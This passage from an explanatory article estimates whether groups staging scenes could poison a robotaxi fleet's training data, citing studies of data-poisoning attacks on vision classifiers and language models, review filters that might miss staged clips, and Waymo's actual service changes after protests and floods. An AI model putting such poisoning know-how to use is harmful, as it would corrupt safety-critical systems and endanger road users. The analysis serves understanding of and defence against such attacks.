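No known group has come close to that much effort. Fifty people once gathered to order Waymos in San Francisco, but only for an evening. The known cases suggest about four recorded incidents a week across Waymo's whole fleet, while the hypothetical group would add 250 staged scenes.

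The company might well notice at that volume, so 12.5 is a misleading forecast. The formula treats each scene separately, but a company that recognised the pattern could discard all the recordings at once. If there were an 80% chance of that, the expected number would fall to 2.5. The most likely result would be zero, with a one-in-five chance of about a dozen.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

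| Assumption | One person, 30 scenes | 50 people, 2,500 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.15 | 12.5 |
| The company keeps every recording | 0.3 | 25 |
| It selects every recording it keeps | 1.5 | 125 |
| It selects 0.03% of them | 0.0005 | 0.04 |
| Half the labels teach the intended lesson | 0.75 | 62.5 |
| One label in 1,000 does | 0.0015 | 0.125 |
| No label does | 0 | 0 |

Selection makes the largest difference in the table, while keeping more recordings can at most double the result. The 0.03% is the share of driving that Xu and colleagues had left after filtering for their research dataset, and at that rate even the group of 50 would probably get nothing through. But nearly all the driving they started with was routine, and a staged scene usually isn't. If odd scenes have roughly a one-in-ten chance of being selected, about 330 times the average, the label becomes the most important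 unknown.

The label is also the factor the company controls most directly. Waymo generates better behaviour for the events it flags and trains on that, so a scene meant to teach dangerous driving would probably be paired with a correction. If someone wanted the cars to be careful around cones, a correct label would teach that caution without corrupting anything. The difficult cases fall between these two, as when the classifier that Patel and colleagues tested learned a false association from correctly labelled images.

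### Why an odd scene gets picked

Most of what a robotaxi records is of little use for training. More data about average driving has limited value, while data about situations the software has rarely met can drastically change how it performs in them, according to Scale AI's *Dmitri Dolgov Waymo Data centric AI*, a summary of a talk by one of Waymo's leaders. Waymo has invested heavily in automating the search for such data. According to *SMc2f* (2026), a paper on searching driving logs, searching them by hand would be too slow and expensive. Its examples of rare and important events include pedestrians crossing unexpectedly against a signal and drivers cutting in aggressively, both of which people also do to take advantage of robotaxis.

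Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, showed how this kind of search can work. The researchers, all at Waymo, first trained software to detect objects on a small set of labelled recordings. They then ran it on a large unlabelled set and gave each object a score for rareness:

rareness = −log(p)

Here p measures how common the object's features are in the data, so an unusual object gets a high score. In an invented example, an object with p = 0.01 would score 4.6 and one with p = 0.000001 would score 13.8. The researchers sent the highest-scoring objects to human labellers until the budget ran out, used software to label the rest, and retrained the detector on everything. Labelling only 3% of the remaining data this way improved performance on rare objects by about 31%.

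They also distinguished rare objects from ones that are merely hard to see. The software learns little from another distant or mostly hidden car, so one version of their method filtered those out. It learns more from a rare object, such as their example of a pedestrian in a Halloween costume. A traffic cone on a bonnet might well score highly too. But the method is for recognising objects, not deciding how to drive, and Waymo may select its data differently today.

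More recent evidence suggests that Waymo's researchers look for some kinds of interference. Xu and colleagues' search criteria included pedestrians "performing unsafe maneuvers specific to the autonomous vehicle". They don't define the phrase further, but it could easily cover someone who steps out to see whether the car will stop. Scenes of that kind are probably much more likely than average to be selected.

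### Who looks at the recording?

A scene's rarity can get it selected, but it can also bring the scene to a person's attention. In Jiang and colleagues' method, people label the strangest objects. They would be unlikely to miss four cones across an empty road with somebody walking away from them. Patel and colleagues also accept that a human audit would easily find wrongly labelled data, so they studied an attack that leaves the labels correct.

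A reviewer may be looking for unusual scenes rather than staged ones, though. The people who filtered Xu and colleagues' dataset rejected 70% of the clips because they weren't unusual enough, and the published description doesn't mention any instruction to look for staged scenes. A convincing prank could therefore pass the filter. The researchers did ask labellers to write down why they had chosen the critical moment in each clip, and a later investigator could check those explanations.

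Other Waymo staff do watch recordings of misuse. International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic* reports that the company reviews footage from its cars and sometimes alerts the police. It would make sense for those staff to warn the people who choose training data, but no public evidence shows whether they do.

Reviewing scenes is probably best at removing those that would have the most obvious effect. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a research review, describes a known trade-off in which stronger poisoning attacks are easier to detect. Cleaning the data before training is one defence. The paper also found few studies of poisoning in the systems that self-driving vehicles use, so it is uncertain how this trade-off works for a commercial fleet.

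### What could a dozen examples do?

Suppose the group of 50 did get a dozen examples into training. Patel and colleagues' results give a rough sense of scale. When they altered the surroundings of 3 of the 37 traffic lights (about 8%) in their simulated town, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 98% to 77%. A dozen clips would be only 0.6% of the 2,037 training clips in Xu and colleagues' dataset, and Waymo's own training data is presumably much larger.

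However, the effect may depend on the number of corrupted samples rather than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could corrupt language models of very different sizes while 100 could not, but these thresholds do not apply directly to driving. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, making a system worse in general typically requires access to more of the data than a targeted attack, which can succeed with a few carefully chosen samples. A person in the street has little chance to choose such samples.

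One surviving recording might also influence training more than its length suggests, because Waymo can simulate variations of it. Waymo would still apply its own standards when judging how the software behaves in those simulations.

Even if training on such scenes changed the driving software, the cars might not behave differently. In Waymo's cars, a separate safety system checks every path the driving software generates against physical limits and traffic laws. This system should stop a car that has learned to drive into something, provided the sensors detect the object. It would probably do less about a car that had learned to stop too readily or avoid a particular street, because both behaviours are within physical limits and often legal.

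The training route therefore looks weak for a person acting alone and uncertain for a large group. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed chances, and a company that trained on nearly every strange recording with little review would be much easier to influence.

### When the company changes the rules

People can change where a whole fleet drives without affecting its training data. The clearest case followed the fires in Los Angeles on 8 June 2025. Waymo removed its cars from downtown and told 404 Media that it had temporarily disabled their ability to drive there. Mathews quotes the company as saying it acted "out of an abundance of caution".

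Waymo also suspended service on the Monday in parts of San Francisco, where vandals had damaged cars the night before and more protests were due, according to SFist's *Waymo Suspends Service In Parts of SF and LA* (2025). Later that week, the company paused service throughout Los Angeles ahead of the "No Kings" protests planned for the weekend (CBS News, 2025). Audacy's *Waymo robotaxis suspended during No Kings protests* reported that the suspension would extend to San Francisco, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix.

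Within a week, damage to a handful of cars had contributed to restrictions in five cities, though a company might keep its cars away from large protests even if nobody had burned one. Waymo didn't have to retrain anything to impose the restrictions. The effect was fast but temporary, because managers could withdraw the service in a day and restore it just as easily.

The changes in Santa Monica were smaller and may last longer. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations* lists what Waymo says it did at the two charging lots, including hiring staff, putting up light and noise barriers, updating software to make the cars quieter, and modifying "vehicle behaviors". The company says these measures reduced noise, light and congestion, but they did not satisfy the judge.

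Waymo didn't specify in its list which behaviours it changed, and there is no clear evidence that it did the rerouting it had discussed with the city. The effect of stacking is also hard to separate from that of the complaints and lawsuits.

Complaints can change a fleet's behaviour without anyone staging a scene. InsideEVs' *Waymo cars honk at each other* describes a feature that made the cars honk when another vehicle reversed too close. It worked well in traffic, according to Waymo, but the cars also honked at one another in the company's parking lots, next to people's homes. After neighbours complained, Waymo updated the software to reduce the noise.

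Attacks on occupied cars have led to less visible change. In its guidance, Waymo tells riders who feel threatened to call 911 or contact its support staff, and warns that the car may not move until the police arrive. Spokespeople have also advised riders to stay inside "unless there's an urgent need to exit", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Riders can ask the car to pull over or change its destination, but Anchorage Daily News reported in 2024 that support staff could not send it along a specific route.

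Waymo may have written this guidance in response to harassment, but the published versions don't give a reason. The guidance also covers what the rider should do and changes little about how the car reacts. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) quotes a passenger who stopped using Waymo at night after an attack and objected, "This can't be the policy to be trapped there." It also raises the question of whether the car should try to get away even if it might hit the attacker. A company could allow that after enough incidents, but it would then have to rely on the car to distinguish an attacker from a confused pedestrian.

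### How accidents compare

Waymo has changed its service more because of incidents that nobody is known to have staged than because of vandalism. In May 2026, the company paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Earlier that month, it had recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because a software defect had caused some to drive into floodwater.

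In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles blocked Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways because of continuing incidents, including cars entering construction zones (CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Waymo responded by taking its cars off freeways in every market (Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026), including those outside the department's authority.

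Someone who wants to change the fleet's behaviour would therefore do better to show a regulator a real fault than to hope that a recording enters the training data. A staged fault might also mislead a regulator, at least at first, but Waymo would have its own recording and a strong reason to share it.

The floods also suggest that changing a fleet's behaviour is difficult even for the company that runs it. Waymo issued a software update after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, robotaxis blocked flooded junctions in San Francisco, which is safer than driving into deep water, so the software may have improved. Still, Waymo's engineers had months, all the recordings and full control of the labels, and a person with a few props would have none of these advantages.

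### What do the cars learn from everyday exploitation?

People who step out in front of robotaxis or cut them off could change the fleet's behaviour without meaning to. If such interference became common enough in the training data, the software might start to predict it and slow the cars earlier, which would give people even more reason to take advantage of them.

Ordinary behaviour could matter more than staged scenes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training set contains 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian at the kerb, and the pedestrian steps out in 2,000 of them, or 2%. A hundred commuters who each stepped out in front of a robotaxi 200 times a year would produce 20,000 such encounters in a year. If recordings were kept and selected at the same rates as before, 1,000 of these would enter the training set and raise the share to about 3%.

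The 50 manipulators could stage the same kind of bluff, and an accurate label would then serve their purpose. Their 2,500 scenes would add 125 examples but raise the share only to about 2.1%. The commuters' unintended effect would have been eight times as large.

Waymo could also respond by making its cars more assertive. There is good evidence that it has done so, but not that exploitation was the reason. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported in June that the cars had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) describes cars that hesitate less, pass closer to obstacles and overtake sooner. Bindley's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a man who noticed that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had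 walked past the front of it.

A senior product director at Waymo told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy streets, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Bindley jokes that the cars are like a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him, but that is not the company's explanation.

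Exploitation may still have contributed. A car that lets everyone merge in front of it will hold up the traffic behind, and engineers trying to fix the delay might make it less willing to yield, whatever the other drivers' motives were. Xu and colleagues' labellers also took one point off a driving path for unnecessary braking or hesitation, but two for a safety problem, a slow reaction or a breach of traffic law. If Waymo used similar scoring rules in production, training on recordings of people bluffing the cars could make the software brake less when it is safe to keep going.

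The cars may become more assertive in some situations and remain timid in others. SFist's 2026 article describes them as still very cautious around crosswalks when pedestrians are nearby. If the change is uneven in this way, drivers who cut in front of robotaxis would gradually lose their advantage, while pedestrians who step out in front of them would keep theirs.
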